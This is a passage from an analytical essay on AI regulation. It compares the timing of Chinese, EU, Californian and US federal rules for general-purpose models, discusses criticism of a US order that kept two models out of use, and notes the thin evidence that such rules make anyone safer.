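Critics with different politics reached similar conclusions. *The Fable Fiasco*, from the free-market R Street Institute, calls the order a form of the pre-clearance that the President had just disclaimed, with even less process. The left-leaning Center for American Progress describes the result as de facto licensing. R Street also notes that the administration had been in a dispute with Anthropic since February over the company's refusal to let the government use its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Without a published standard, outsiders have trouble telling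 whether the order is a safety measure or a continuation of that dispute.

To avoid these faults, the government needed a stated threshold, written reasons, a chance for the company to respond and a law meant for the purpose. A study of sepsis alarms would not have provided these. The government could have borrowed them from the agencies that recall cars or withdraw medicines, which have used such procedures for decades. This supports learning from older safety institutions, as Kasirzadeh recommends, more than it supports finishing work on narrow AI first.

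### Speed and results

China, with its earlier rules to build on, was much the fastest to respond to ChatGPT.

| | Rules on narrow systems took effect | Duties on general-purpose models took effect | Time after ChatGPT's launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | March 2022 | August 2023 | 8 months |
| European Union | First bans in February 2025; main duties from December 2027 | August 2025 | 32 months |
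| California | Main general duties from January 2027 | January 2026 | 37 months |
| US federal government | No general law | June 2026, by order to one company | 42 months |

The speed of China's generative AI rules may owe more to the CAC's powers than to its earlier experience with news feeds, though the registry probably did save time. A Chinese agency can issue binding rules without a vote in the legislature, whereas the AI Act needed the approval of the European Parliament and of a qualified majority of the EU's 27 national governments. China was also slow when it considered a national AI law, which would have had to go through its legislature. The government announced in June 2023 that it would prepare a draft, and in 2025 it added a clause on AI to an existing law instead.

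None of these dates shows that anyone is safer. China counts accepted filings, the EU has sent questions, and the American order kept two models out of use for 19 days without any public evidence that it prevented an attack. The evidence for rules on narrow systems is no better. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) checked 391 employers for the bias audits that New York City requires and found that 18 had published one. The others may not have broken the law, because it gives employers considerable discretion to decide whether it covers their tools. Because of that discretion, the published audits could not show whether hiring had become fairer.

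The EU may be the first to produce better evidence. The Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic, among other things, how they changed their security and safety practices after the incidents. If they describe fixes, and later records show that those fixes stopped similar break-ins, a government will have reduced harm from the strongest models before its main duties for narrow systems took effect. A defender of the prerequisite claim could still point out that the Act's drafters spent years on narrow systems first, and that the duty to report incidents started with those systems.
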